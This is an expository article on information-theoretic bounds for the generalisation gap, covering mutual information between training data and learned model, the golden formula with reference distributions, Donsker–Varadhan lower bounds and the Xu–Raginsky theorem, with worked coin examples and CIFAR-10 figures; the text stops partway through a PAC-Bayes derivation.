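# Mutual information as a measure of generalisation: bounds through a reference distribution and the golden formula

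## Training data, learned models and the information between them

Generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to do well on examples that were not used to train it. A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones, because it has fitted accidents of the sample as well as regularities that hold in general. One way to bound this difference is to use information theory to measure how much the trained model reveals about its training data. The less it reveals, the less it can overfit. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) extended earlier work by Russo and Zou on bias in data analysis and bounded the expected difference using the *mutual information* between the training data and the model. Mutual information is easy to define but almost impossible to compute, so much of the later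 theory consists of ways to avoid computing it directly.

### Losses, gap and excess risk

The *training set* S is a list of n examples, Z₁ to Zₙ. In image classification, each example is a picture together with its label. The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown *data distribution*. A *learning algorithm* turns S into a *learned model* W, also called the hypothesis. For a neural network, W is usually the list of all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

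Training often involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same S can lead to different models. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, therefore treat the algorithm as a conditional distribution P(W|S), which assigns a probability to each possible model given the training set. A deterministic algorithm is the special case that puts all the probability on a single model.

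A *loss function* ℓ(w, z) scores model w on example z, and a larger score is worse. In classification the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter:

training loss: L_S(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, Z₁) + … + ℓ(w, Zₙ)]

loss on new data: L(w) = average of ℓ(w, Z) over a fresh example Z from the data distribution

Anyone who holds the data can compute the training loss L_S(W). The loss on new data, L(W), depends on the unknown distribution, so practitioners estimate it from test examples kept out of training. The *generalisation gap* is L(W) − L_S(W). Since S and W are both random, the gap is random too, and "average gap" here means the average over the draw of the training set and the randomness in the algorithm. The average gap is zero for a model fixed before seeing the data, but it need not be zero when the algorithm picks W because it does well on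 S.

A small gap does not make a model good, since a model can be equally bad on old and new data. The *excess risk* is the difference between L(W) and the lowest loss on new data that any available model achieves. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, split it as follows:

excess risk = gap + [L_S(W) − min L_S] + [min L_S − min L]

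The first bracket is how far training fell short of the best possible fit to S. The second bracket is never positive on average, because the lowest loss on S is at most the best model's loss on S, which on average equals that model's true risk. So an algorithm has a small average excess risk if it fits its training data nearly as well as possible and has a small average gap.

The average generalisation gap can be positive even when the excess risk is zero. Suppose the training set is one flip of a fair coin, S = 0 or 1, and the algorithm outputs W = S with probability 0.9 and the opposite value with probability 0.1. W predicts the next flip, and the loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. The average training loss is 0.1 and the average loss on a new flip is 0.5, so the average gap is 0.4. The excess risk is zero because no prediction of a fair coin has an expected loss below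 0.5. The decomposition above gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.

### Why counting parameters does not settle the matter

The older way to control the gap is to control it for every model in a class at once. For a finite class of N models and a loss between 0 and 1, one standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − β over the training set, every model in the class has a gap of at most

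√(2 ln(2N/β) / n)

A network with d parameters, each stored in 64 bits, can take at most 2^(64d) different values, so ln N is at most 64d · ln 2. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give this calculation and remark that it is too demanding for large networks. For a network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is about 54, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that every model satisfies it.

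*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that made it much harder to hope that a subtler measure of the class would succeed where the crude count fails. The researchers replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones, and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Random labels carry no pattern, so no model can do better than about 10% on test images. The networks still fitted the random training labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three networks, all trained without data augmentation or weight decay (two common devices against overfitting). All three reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

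| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The Inception network has a gap of about 14 percentage points on true labels and about 90 on random ones. The architecture, parameter count and training procedure were the same in both runs, so nothing that depends only on these can explain the difference. The table also shows that, on true labels, the fully connected network has a gap more than three times as large as Inception's with only 5% more parameters, which is further evidence against parameter counts.

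Zhang and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, where a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. They also showed theoretically that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

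A small parameter count does not rule out overfitting either. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but it can produce every pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. The family of thresholds on a line ("label everything below a as positive") also has one parameter, but it cannot produce every pattern of labels on even two points. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the sine family to argue that a parameter count is only one description of a class and need not reflect how flexibly the class fits data.

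Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class, because the random labels should then have produced a high training error. The experiment does not contradict the classical theorems, which show that a class must be simple if one wants a guarantee for every data distribution. A very rich class could still do well on a particular distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues also complain that newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual models, such as small weights, without a theorem that connects that simplicity to the generalisation gap.

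Mutual information depends on both the algorithm and the data distribution, so it can take different values on true and on random labels. Xu and Raginsky count this joint dependence as an advantage over older measures, which depend only on the class of models or only on the algorithm. A theorem also connects mutual information to the average generalisation gap.

### KL divergence and mutual information

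The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over all outcomes w, and for continuous quantities it becomes an integral over densities. A base-2 logarithm gives the result in *bits*, and the natural logarithm gives it in *nats*. One bit is about 0.693 nats. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are equal.

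In data compression, the divergence D(P‖Q) is roughly the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. The order of the two distributions matters. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate this with a fair die and a die that only shows even numbers. If the even-only die is P and the fair die is Q, the divergence is 1 bit. With the roles exchanged it is infinite, because a code designed for even numbers may have no codeword for a 3.

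Mutual information applies this comparison to the output of a learning algorithm. Write P(W) for the overall distribution of the learned model, which is the average of P(W|S) over all training sets that the data distribution could have produced. It describes what someone would expect of W who knows the algorithm and the data distribution but has not seen S. Then

I(W;S) = average over S of D( P(W|S) ‖ P(W) )

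I(W;S) is large when the learned model W depends heavily on the training set S. When W and S take finitely many values, it can also be written as I(W;S) = H(S) − H(S|W). Here H(S) is the *entropy* of S, the average of −log P(S), which measures how uncertain S is, and H(S|W) is the uncertainty about S that remains once W is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the model gives as much information about the data as the data give about the model.

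In the coin example both forms are easy to work out. By symmetry P(W) gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. If S = 0, the algorithm gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

The case S = 1 gives the same number, so I(W;S) is about 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. Entropies give the same value, since S starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and seeing W leaves 0.469 bits. The output matches the data nine times in ten but carries only about half the information in the data, because someone who sees only W cannot tell whether it is one of the mismatches.

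### Two extremes and two rules

If an algorithm ignores its data, P(W|S) equals P(W) for every S, so every divergence is zero and I(W;S) = 0. The average gap is also zero, because the training examples are no different from new ones for such a model. At the other extreme, an algorithm copies its data into the weights. W then determines S, so I(W;S) = H(S), which is all the information in the data and would be 1 bit in the coin example. Hellström and colleagues point out that the mutual information is infinite if the data and the weights are both continuous and W is a deterministic function of S. A bound that uses it is then vacuous.

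High mutual information I(W;S) makes overfitting possible but not inevitable. For example, storing the whole training set in weights that have no effect on any model's predictions would raise I(W;S) to its maximum without changing the generalisation gap.

If an algorithm chooses among k models, I(W;S) is also at most log k, which is 64d bits for a model with d 64-bit parameters. The parameter count therefore limits how much information a network can hold about its data, while the mutual information measures how much it holds on average when trained by a given algorithm.

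Later proofs rely heavily on two rules. The *data processing inequality* is I(V;S) ≤ I(W;S), which holds when V is computed from W without further access to S, so processing W cannot add information about S. The *chain rule* is I(A,B;S) = I(A;S) + I(B;S|A), where the last term is the information B gives about S when A is already known.

The chain rule gives a lower bound on I(W;S) in the random-label experiment. The training set S consists of images and labels, and the information that the weights W give about both is at least the information they give about the labels when the images are already known. If the network fits every random labelling perfectly, running it on the images recovers all 50,000 labels. Each label is a uniform choice among ten, worth log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so I(W;S) is at least about 166,000 bits. With true labels the same argument gives a very small lower bound, because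 the image nearly determines its label. I(W;S) could still be large in that case, but fitting the labels no longer requires it to be.

### Why nobody can compute it for a real network

P(W) is hard to compute because it is an average over every training set that the data distribution could produce. The coin example has only two possible training sets, so the average takes one line. For a real problem the data distribution is unknown, and an engineer typically has one training set and a handful of trained models. Even if the 50,000 images were fixed and only the labels could vary, there would be 10^50,000 possible training sets, each with its own distribution over more than a million weights. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call the difficulty of evaluating such quantities the main criticism of the approach, since crude substitutes often lead to vacuous bounds.

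Xu and Raginsky tried to design an algorithm that minimises training loss plus a penalty on I(W;S), but the algorithm could not use this penalty because it depends on the unknown data distribution. They replaced P(W) with an arbitrary distribution Q over models, which increases the average divergence or leaves it unchanged. The identity that gives the exact increase is known as the golden formula.

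## The golden formula: bounding mutual information with any reference distribution

For any fixed distribution Q over models, the golden formula expresses the mutual information between the training set S and the learned model W as a difference of two KL divergences:

I(W;S) = average over S of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) − D( P(W) ‖ Q )

The formula requires the second term to be finite. Q is the *reference distribution*, which the analyst can choose freely. The first term compares the algorithm's output distribution on each training set with Q. The second term, the *mismatch*, compares the overall output distribution P(W) with Q, and is exactly the amount by which the first term exceeds the mutual information. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) similarly describes the first term as a mutual information with a "mismatched marginal".

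### Proof

Suppose first that S and W take finitely many values. For one training set s and one model w, insert P(w) into the ratio and split the logarithm:

log [P(w|s) / Q(w)] = log [P(w|s) / P(w)] + log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Now average every term over the pairs (s, w) that occur in practice, with s drawn from the data distribution and w from P(W|s). On the left, averaging over w gives D(P(W|s)‖Q), and averaging that over s gives the first term of the golden formula. The middle logarithm becomes I(W;S), by the definition of mutual information. The last logarithm does not contain s, so its average depends only on how often each model turns up overall:

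Σ_s P(s) Σ_w P(w|s) log [P(w)/Q(w)] = Σ_w P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)] = D( P(W) ‖ Q )

Together these give

average over S of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) = I(W;S) + D( P(W) ‖ Q )

and subtracting the mismatch from both sides gives the golden formula. For continuous weights, densities take the place of probabilities.

The version with the plus sign holds for every Q, even when some terms are infinite. The subtraction fails when both of its terms are infinite, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. This happens in ordinary cases. Suppose the data can take only finitely many values, the algorithm is deterministic, and Q is a normal distribution over real-valued weights. The algorithm then has only finitely many possible outputs, and Q gives each of them probability zero. The average divergence and the mismatch are both infinite, although I(W;S) is finite because it is at most the entropy of S. A discrete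 Q that gives every possible output positive probability avoids the problem.

### Four references for one coin

In the earlier coin example, where W copies one fair flip with probability 0.9, the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Suppose an analyst does not know that P(W) gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and guesses Q = (0.7, 0.3), meaning probability 0.7 for W = 0 and 0.3 for W = 1. The two divergences are

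S = 0: 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168 bits

S = 1: 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.7) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.146 bits

Their average is 0.657 bits. The mismatch is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126 bits, and subtracting it from the average gives 0.531 bits. The table shows the same calculation for three other references, in bits.

| Q | Divergence if S = 0 | Divergence if S = 1 | Average | Mismatch | Difference |
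|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.168 | 1.146 | 0.657 | 0.126 | 0.531 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 2.536 | 1.268 | 0.737 | 0.531 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.208 | 5.512 | 2.860 | 2.329 | 0.531 |

The reference (0.9, 0.1) matches the algorithm's output distribution exactly when S = 0, but the divergence when S = 1 grows by more than the divergence when S = 0 shrinks. With (1, 0) the average would be infinite, because that reference gives zero probability to an output that the algorithm sometimes produces.

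### An upper bound from every Q, and the best one

The mismatch is a KL divergence and therefore never negative. Dropping it leaves an upper bound that holds for every Q:

I(W;S) ≤ average over S of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q )

The bound is exact when the mismatch is zero, which happens only if Q = P(W). So I(W;S) is the minimum of the average divergence over all Q, and if I(W;S) is finite, P(W) is the only Q that attains it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2016) call this result "mutual information as center of gravity" in *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information*, a chapter of their MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes.

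The golden formula resembles a fact about squared distances. Two points at 1 and 9 on a line have their centre at 5, and their average squared distance from it is 16. Their average squared distance from 8 is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, which is 16 plus the squared distance from 8 to the centre. In the golden formula, the distributions P(W|S) replace the points, KL divergence replaces squared distance, P(W) is the centre, and Q replaces the position 8. Mutual information then measures how widely the algorithm's outputs spread around their centre as the training set varies. The analogy is limited because KL divergence is not symmetric. If Q were the first argument instead of the second, the Q that minimises the average divergence would be a normalised geometric mean of the distributions P(W|S), not their ordinary average.

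The formula also has an interpretation in data compression. Suppose someone sends the learned model to a colleague using a code designed for Q. A code designed for P(W|S) would be the most efficient, but the colleague would need to know S to decode the message. The average divergence is roughly the average number of extra bits that the code for Q uses. Of these, I(W;S) bits are unavoidable with any single code that works for all training sets, and the rest, the mismatch, come from a poor choice of code.

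A reference distribution helps in practice because P(W|S) is often simple when P(W) is not. Consider an algorithm with a single weight W, which calculates a number m(S) from the data and adds normal noise with variance 1. Given S, W has a normal distribution, but P(W) is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each possible training set. Suppose m(S) has variance 4 across training sets. A normal reference centred on the mean of m(S) with variance 1 gives an average divergence of 4/2 = 2 nats. Increasing the reference's variance to 5, the variance of W, lowers this to ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats. Both calculations need only the mean and variance of m(S).

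If m(S) is itself normal, the wider reference equals P(W) and 0.80 nats is the exact mutual information. If m(S) is instead +2 or −2 with equal probability, the mutual information is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, because m(S) takes only two values. At least 0.11 of the 0.80 nats is then due to the mismatch between the reference and P(W).

### What Q may depend on

Q does not have to be close to P(W) or related to the algorithm. It can be a guess, such as a normal distribution centred on zero, or the output of a simpler procedure that ignores the data, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. A code for models also defines a reference, with Q(w) equal to 2 to the power of minus the length of w's codeword in bits. If the algorithm always outputs the same model for a given S, the divergence is exactly the length of that model's codeword. Later work on large networks builds references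 from codes.

Q may even depend on the unknown data distribution. The golden formula averages over training sets drawn from one data distribution, so a Q that depends only on that distribution is the same for all of them. We can't calculate such a Q for a real problem, but we can still use it in a proof.

Q must not depend on the examples when we bound the information W contains about them. If it did, we could set Q = P(W|S) for each training set, and every divergence would be zero. In the coin example, the bound on the information W contains about S would then be zero, although the true value is 0.531 bits and the average generalisation gap is 0.4.

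The same error can enter in a less obvious way. Suppose an analyst prepares the two references (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) in advance, looks at S, and reports the smaller divergence. Each reference is legitimate alone, but the reported number is zero every time. The remedy is to fix the average of the candidates as the reference. If Q is the average of K candidates Q₁ to Q_K, then Q(w) is at least Q_k(w)/K for every model w, and therefore

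D( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) ≤ D( P(W|S) ‖ Q_k ) + log K for every k

Choosing the best of 1,000 references after training therefore adds at most about 10 bits to the bound. In the coin example, the average of the two candidates is (0.5, 0.5), which is the best possible reference. Its divergence is 0.531 bits, within the bound of 0 + 1 bits.

Even with a good Q, the bound averages over training sets, and the divergence for a single set can be well below the mutual information. With Q = (0.7, 0.3), for example, the divergence for S = 0 is 0.168 bits, less than a third of the mutual information. PAC-Bayes bounds address this by using the divergence for the observed training set. They hold with high probability over the draw of that set, but include an extra term for the probability of failure.

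### References that use part of the data

The rule about examples allows a useful exception. Let U be any side variable, and let Q_U be a reference that may depend on it. For each fixed value of U the proof above works unchanged, and averaging over U gives

I(W;S|U) = average of D( P(W|S,U) ‖ Q_U ) − average of D( P(W|U) ‖ Q_U )

when the last average is finite. The best reference is now P(W|U), which is the distribution that someone would expect for the model who has seen U but not the rest of S.

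Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, use this with U equal to part of the training set. Split S into two parts A and B. The reference may use A in any way, for instance by training on it, and the average divergence then bounds the information that W gives about B when A is known. Since A and B are independent, this is also a bound on the information that W gives about B alone:

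I(W;B) ≤ I(W;B|A) ≤ average of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q_A )

For example, let A and B be two fair coin flips, and let the algorithm's output W be a copy of one of them, chosen at random. W then carries 0.5 bits about the pair. Given A, W equals A with probability 0.75, so the best reference that depends on A gives the value of A that probability. The average divergence from this reference is 0.311 bits, which equals I(W;B|A). If the reference instead gives the value of A probability 0.9, the average divergence is 0.444 bits, of which 0.133 bits come from the mismatch with the best reference. Without conditioning on A, W carries only 0.189 bits about B.

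The example also shows a drawback of conditioning on A. Part of the 0.311 bits exists only because someone who knows A and sees a different W can be sure that the algorithm copied B. Negrea and colleagues accept this increase because I(W;B) depends on the unknown data distribution, while a reference trained on A can predict the rest of training well enough to give a much smaller value than a reference fixed in advance. A second drawback is that the resulting bound covers only the gap on the examples in B, and a smaller B gives a less reliable average. They choose the split at random, so averaging over all splits gives a result for the whole training set. Their main application is to training with added noise, where the reference predicts each step from the examples in A.

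U can also include the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it processes the examples. This makes P(W|S,U) simpler but can raise the information. In the example with one coin flip, let U record whether the algorithm reverses the outcome. W and U together determine S, so I(W;S|U) is 1 bit, compared with 0.531 bits without U. Conditioning on all the randomness in a training run makes the algorithm deterministic, and the information can then be infinite.

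### The largest divergence over training sets

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, go one step further and replace the average divergence with the largest one:

I(W;S) ≤ average over S of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) ≤ largest D( P(W|S) ‖ Q ) over all possible S

This bound is looser, giving 1.146 bits instead of 0.657 for Q = (0.7, 0.3) in the coin example. But it is easy to use in proofs because it doesn't require knowing how likely each training set is.

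An example from Bassily and colleagues shows how much the bound can improve when the reference depends on the data distribution. Each rule labels one of N positions 1 and the others 0. The learner sees at most N/2 examples and picks uniformly among the rules that fit them. The reference gives the true rule probability ½ and splits the other half equally among the remaining N − 1 rules. If the position that the true rule labels 1 appears in the training set, the learner outputs the true rule, and the divergence from the reference is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Otherwise the learner picks uniformly among at least N/2 rules, and the divergence is at most 2 bits. The mutual information between the learned rule and the training set is therefore at most 2 bits, however large N is.

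A reference that treats all N rules equally would give a much worse result. With N = 2²⁰, the divergence would be 20 bits whenever the special position appeared. The better reference uses the true rule, which is part of the data distribution, but not the learner's particular examples. The learner does not need to know the reference, and the 2-bit limit holds whichever rule is true.

For thresholds on a line of N points, a reference distribution that puts more weight on thresholds near the true one gives a bound of log₂ log₂ N plus a constant for the same kind of learner. The bound grows very slowly with N. The constant in the proof is 1, which gives about 5.3 bits for a million points.

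When S and W take finitely many values, choosing Q to minimise the largest divergence makes this bound equal to the *channel capacity* of the algorithm, a quantity from communication theory. The capacity is the most information that W could carry about S under any distribution over training sets, including distributions in which the examples are not independent. The cruder bound therefore also covers data that learning theory usually excludes, which is one reason why it can be loose.

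### Where the formula comes from

The identity is much older than its use in learning theory. Flemming Topsøe published it in 1967 in a paper on channel capacity, and Imre Csiszár and János Körner included it in their 1981 textbook on information theory. Polyanskiy and Wu titled the theorem "golden formula" in the lecture notes they used at MIT and the University of Illinois. Physicists know the version for quantum states as Donald's identity, which *Relative Entropy in Quantum Information* derives by the same step of adding and subtracting a logarithm.

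The formula also entered learning theory separately, through PAC-Bayes. Ten years before Xu and Raginsky's paper, Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, wrote the average divergence from the "posterior" P(W|S) to the "prior" Q as a mutual information plus a mismatch. Despite their names, neither distribution needs to come from Bayesian statistics. Catoni pointed out that the best prior is the average posterior. This is usually no better known than the data distribution, so one has to accept a less concentrated prior and a looser measure of how much the model depends on the sample.

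Catoni also developed a way to reduce the mismatch, called *localisation*. It starts from an ordinary prior π and gives more weight to models with a low true error rate R(w):

Q(w) proportional to π(w) · exp(−βR(w))

where β controls how strongly the reference favours good models. A learning algorithm that works well also concentrates on such models, so this Q should lie closer to P(W) than π does. It depends on R and hence on the unknown data distribution, which the golden formula allows. The difficulty is that nobody can evaluate the divergence to it. A central part of Catoni's work is therefore to prove upper bounds on this divergence that use only the training data. The more refined bounds are better for very large samples but have worse constants, and Catoni advised practitioners with complex data to try the simplest ones first.

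### Bounding KL divergence from below

The golden formula gives upper bounds on mutual information. Lower bounds on a KL divergence come from the *Donsker–Varadhan formula*, which uses a test function f instead of a reference distribution. For any function f of the outcome for which the second average is finite,

D(P‖Q) ≥ (average of f under P) − ln (average of e^f under Q)

in nats, and the largest value of the right-hand side over all f equals the divergence. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a proof that also shows how much each f loses. Define a new distribution Q_f by multiplying Q(w) by e^f(w) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Splitting a log-ratio as before gives

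(average of f under P) − ln (average of e^f under Q) = D(P‖Q) − D(P‖Q_f)

The last divergence is never negative, which proves the bound, and it is zero when f = ln(P/Q).

In the coin example with S = 0, P is (0.9, 0.1) and the best reference is (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of 0.368 nats. The test function f(0) = 1, f(1) = 0 gives 0.9 − ln((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.280 nats. Raising f(0) to ln 9 ≈ 2.197 gives the full 0.368 nats.

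Mutual information also has a lower bound that mirrors the golden formula. Instead of guessing the distribution of models, one guesses the training set from the model. If R(s|w) is any such guess, then

I(W;S) ≥ average of log [ R(S|W) / P(S) ]

and the loss is the average divergence between the true distribution of S given W and the guess. Someone who sees W in the coin example and bets on S = W with probability 0.8 obtains 0.478 bits. Together with the reference (0.7, 0.3), this places the mutual information between 0.478 and 0.657 bits without any use of P(W).

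If f is a multiple of the gap between a model's loss on new data and its training loss, the Donsker–Varadhan formula turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on the average gap.

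## How mutual information bounds the generalisation gap

The average gap of a trained model comes entirely from the dependence between W and S. The mutual information I(W;S) measures this dependence by comparing two kinds of pair. A *real pair* (S, W) is a training set with the model trained on it. An *independent pair* (S, W′) is the same training set with a model that the algorithm produced from another training set. I(W;S) is the KL divergence between the distribution of real pairs and that of independent pairs, so the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies to it.

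### The proof

The proof needs one assumption about the loss. For a fixed model w, the loss ℓ(w, Z) is *σ-sub-Gaussian* if, for every number λ,

average of exp( λ[ℓ(w, Z) − L(w)] ) ≤ exp( λ²σ²/2 )

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ gives equality, so the condition means that large deviations of the loss are about as rare as for a normal distribution, or rarer. Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ = ½, whatever the data distribution. If each loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, the average over n independent examples is sub-Gaussian with constant σ/√n.

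Let g(S, W) = L(W) − L_S(W) be the gap, and use λg as the test function:

I(W;S) ≥ λ · (average of g over real pairs) − ln (average of e^(λg) over independent pairs)

The first average is the average generalisation gap. In an independent pair the model has nothing to do with the training set, so for each fixed w the sub-Gaussian condition limits the average of e^(λg) to exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). The same limit holds after averaging over w. Therefore

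I(W;S) ≥ λ · (average gap) − λ²σ²/(2n)

This holds for every λ. The right-hand side is largest at λ = n · (average gap)/σ², where it equals n · (average gap)²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives the theorem of Xu and Raginsky:

|average gap| ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n )

Some proofs use the training loss itself as the test function. The generalisation gap is a safer choice, because the population loss L(w) varies from model to model and the sub-Gaussian condition on individual losses does not limit that variation.

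In the coin example, n is 1, σ is ½ and I(W;S) is 0.368 nats, so the bound is 0.429, compared with a true average gap of 0.4. The difference comes entirely from the sub-Gaussian step, since the Donsker–Varadhan step is exact at λ = ln 9.

Russo and Zou, in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015), had already proved a version for an analyst who selects one of finitely many results. Their bound uses the mutual information between the selected model and the list of all the models' training losses. This quantity is never larger than I(W;S), because S determines the list, and it does not depend on anything in the data that affects no model's loss. Xu and Raginsky extended the result to infinite classes and replaced this quantity with I(W;S), which is easier to evaluate. For several families of selection rules, Russo and Zou also proved that the error is at least as large as the information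 used.

The bound can be close to the true average gap in a realistic case of overfitting. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 models, whose training losses vary independently and normally around the same true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. Each model is equally likely to be chosen, so I(W;S) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The bound is then 3.72 standard errors (σ/√n), and the true average gap is 3.24 standard errors.

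### What the numbers look like

For a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is √(I(W;S)/(2n)). The golden formula replaces I(W;S) by something an analyst can hope to calculate:

|average gap| ≤ √( (average over S of D(P(W|S)‖Q)) / (2n) )

The table gives its value for n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Average divergence from Q (nats) | Nats per example | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
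| 100 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1.00 |

If I(W;S) is 1,000 nats and Q equals P(W), the bound is 0.10. A reference with a mismatch of 500 nats raises the average divergence to 1,500 nats and the bound to about 0.12. The square root reduces the effect of a poor reference, but the bound still becomes vacuous when the average divergence reaches 2 nats per example. For a neural network, 1,000 nats is very little, since 23 weights of 64 bits can store that much and the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1.6 million weights.

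The theorem also implies that an algorithm with a given average gap must extract at least 2n · (gap)² nats from its data. If the Inception network's gap of 14.25 percentage points on the true CIFAR-10 labels is typical of its training procedure, the trained weights contain at least 2,000 nats about the training set. On random labels, the mutual information is at least 166,000 bits, or about 115,000 nats, so the theorem's upper bound on the gap is at least 1.07, compared with a true gap of 0.9.

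### An average over training sets

The theorem limits the gap averaged over all training sets, so positive gaps on some sets could cancel negative gaps on others. Xu and Raginsky also show that the average absolute gap, in which gaps cannot cancel, is at most √(2σ²(I(W;S) + ln 2)/n). The extra ln 2 is negligible when I(W;S) is 1,000 nats.

A guarantee for most training sets is much more expensive. Xu and Raginsky prove that, with probability at least 1 − β over the training set and the algorithm's randomness,

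|gap| ≤ √( (8σ²/n) · [ I(W;S)/β + ln(2/β) ] )

The proof uses about 1/β runs of the algorithm on independent training sets, and a monitor who knows the true losses and reports the run with the largest gap. The runs' outputs together contain at most I(W;S)/β nats of information about their training sets, and the monitor's choice adds only ln(2/β) nats, so the theorem for averages limits the expected size of the largest gap. If a single run exceeded the claimed limit with probability above β, the largest gap among the 1/β runs would exceed it more than half the time, and its expected size would exceed the limit from that theorem.

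With I(W;S) = 1,000, n = 50,000 and β = 0.05, this bound is 0.89, compared with 0.10 for the average. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, take a shorter route that gives about half that. A *change-of-measure inequality* limits the probability of an event under one distribution by its probability under another and a divergence between the two. Liu and colleagues derive such inequalities from the data processing inequality, applied to a yes/no question about the pair: is the gap at least η? For independent pairs the answer is yes with probability at most 2 · exp(−nη²/(2σ²)). Let p be the probability of a yes for real pairs. The KL divergence between the two answers cannot exceed I(W;S), and it follows that

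p ≤ ( I(W;S) + ln 2 ) / ( nη²/(2σ²) − ln 2 )

Setting p = 0.05 gives η ≈ 0.45.

Some factor like 1/β is unavoidable if we know only the average divergence. The divergence could be 20,000 nats on one training set in twenty and zero on the others, which also averages 1,000 nats. On the sets with high divergence, this allows a gap of √(20,000/100,000), again about 0.45.

For KL divergence, the inequality of Liu and colleagues only matches the best earlier one, but it improves on earlier results for other measures of dependence, such as the squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences. With some of these measures, the bound also grows far more slowly as the required confidence rises. One example is the χ² divergence. It is the average of the ratio P/Q under P, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. If a deterministic algorithm is equally likely to output any of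 e^1,000 models, its mutual information is 1,000 nats, and the χ² inequality gives a gap of at most about 0.10 with probability 95%. However, χ² is much more sensitive to rare, extreme ratios and can be enormous or infinite when I(W;S) is modest.

Liu and colleagues also use the *hockey-stick divergence*, the largest amount by which the probability of any event under P exceeds γ times its probability under Q. It suits approximate *differential privacy*, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any output, up to a small leftover probability. When that leftover is above zero, only this one of the measures they consider has an explicit, finite and non-trivial limit. They say it is not yet clear which of their bounds is preferable in which setting, and that numerical tests are needed to find how tight the bounds are for practical algorithms.

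### PAC-Bayes bounds

*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the mutual information bound and PAC-Bayes bounds, which use the divergence for the training set at hand, both follow from an inequality due to Tong Zhang.

For a sub-Gaussian loss the inequality takes the following form. Fix λ > 0 and a reference Q. Let G(S) be the gap for training set S, averaged over the models that the algorithm might output for it, and define

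X(S) = nλ · G(S) − nλ²σ²/2 − D( P(W|S) ‖ Q )

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, applied to P(W|S) and Q for one training set, limits e^X(S) by an average over models drawn from Q. Because Q does not depend on S, one may average over training sets first and models second, and the sub-Gaussian condition then gives

average over S of e^X(S) ≤ 1

This exchange of averages is the step that fails if Q depends on the training examples.

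Two standard facts turn the inequality into bounds. Since the exponential function is convex, the average of X(S) is at most zero. Dividing by nλ and choosing the best λ gives

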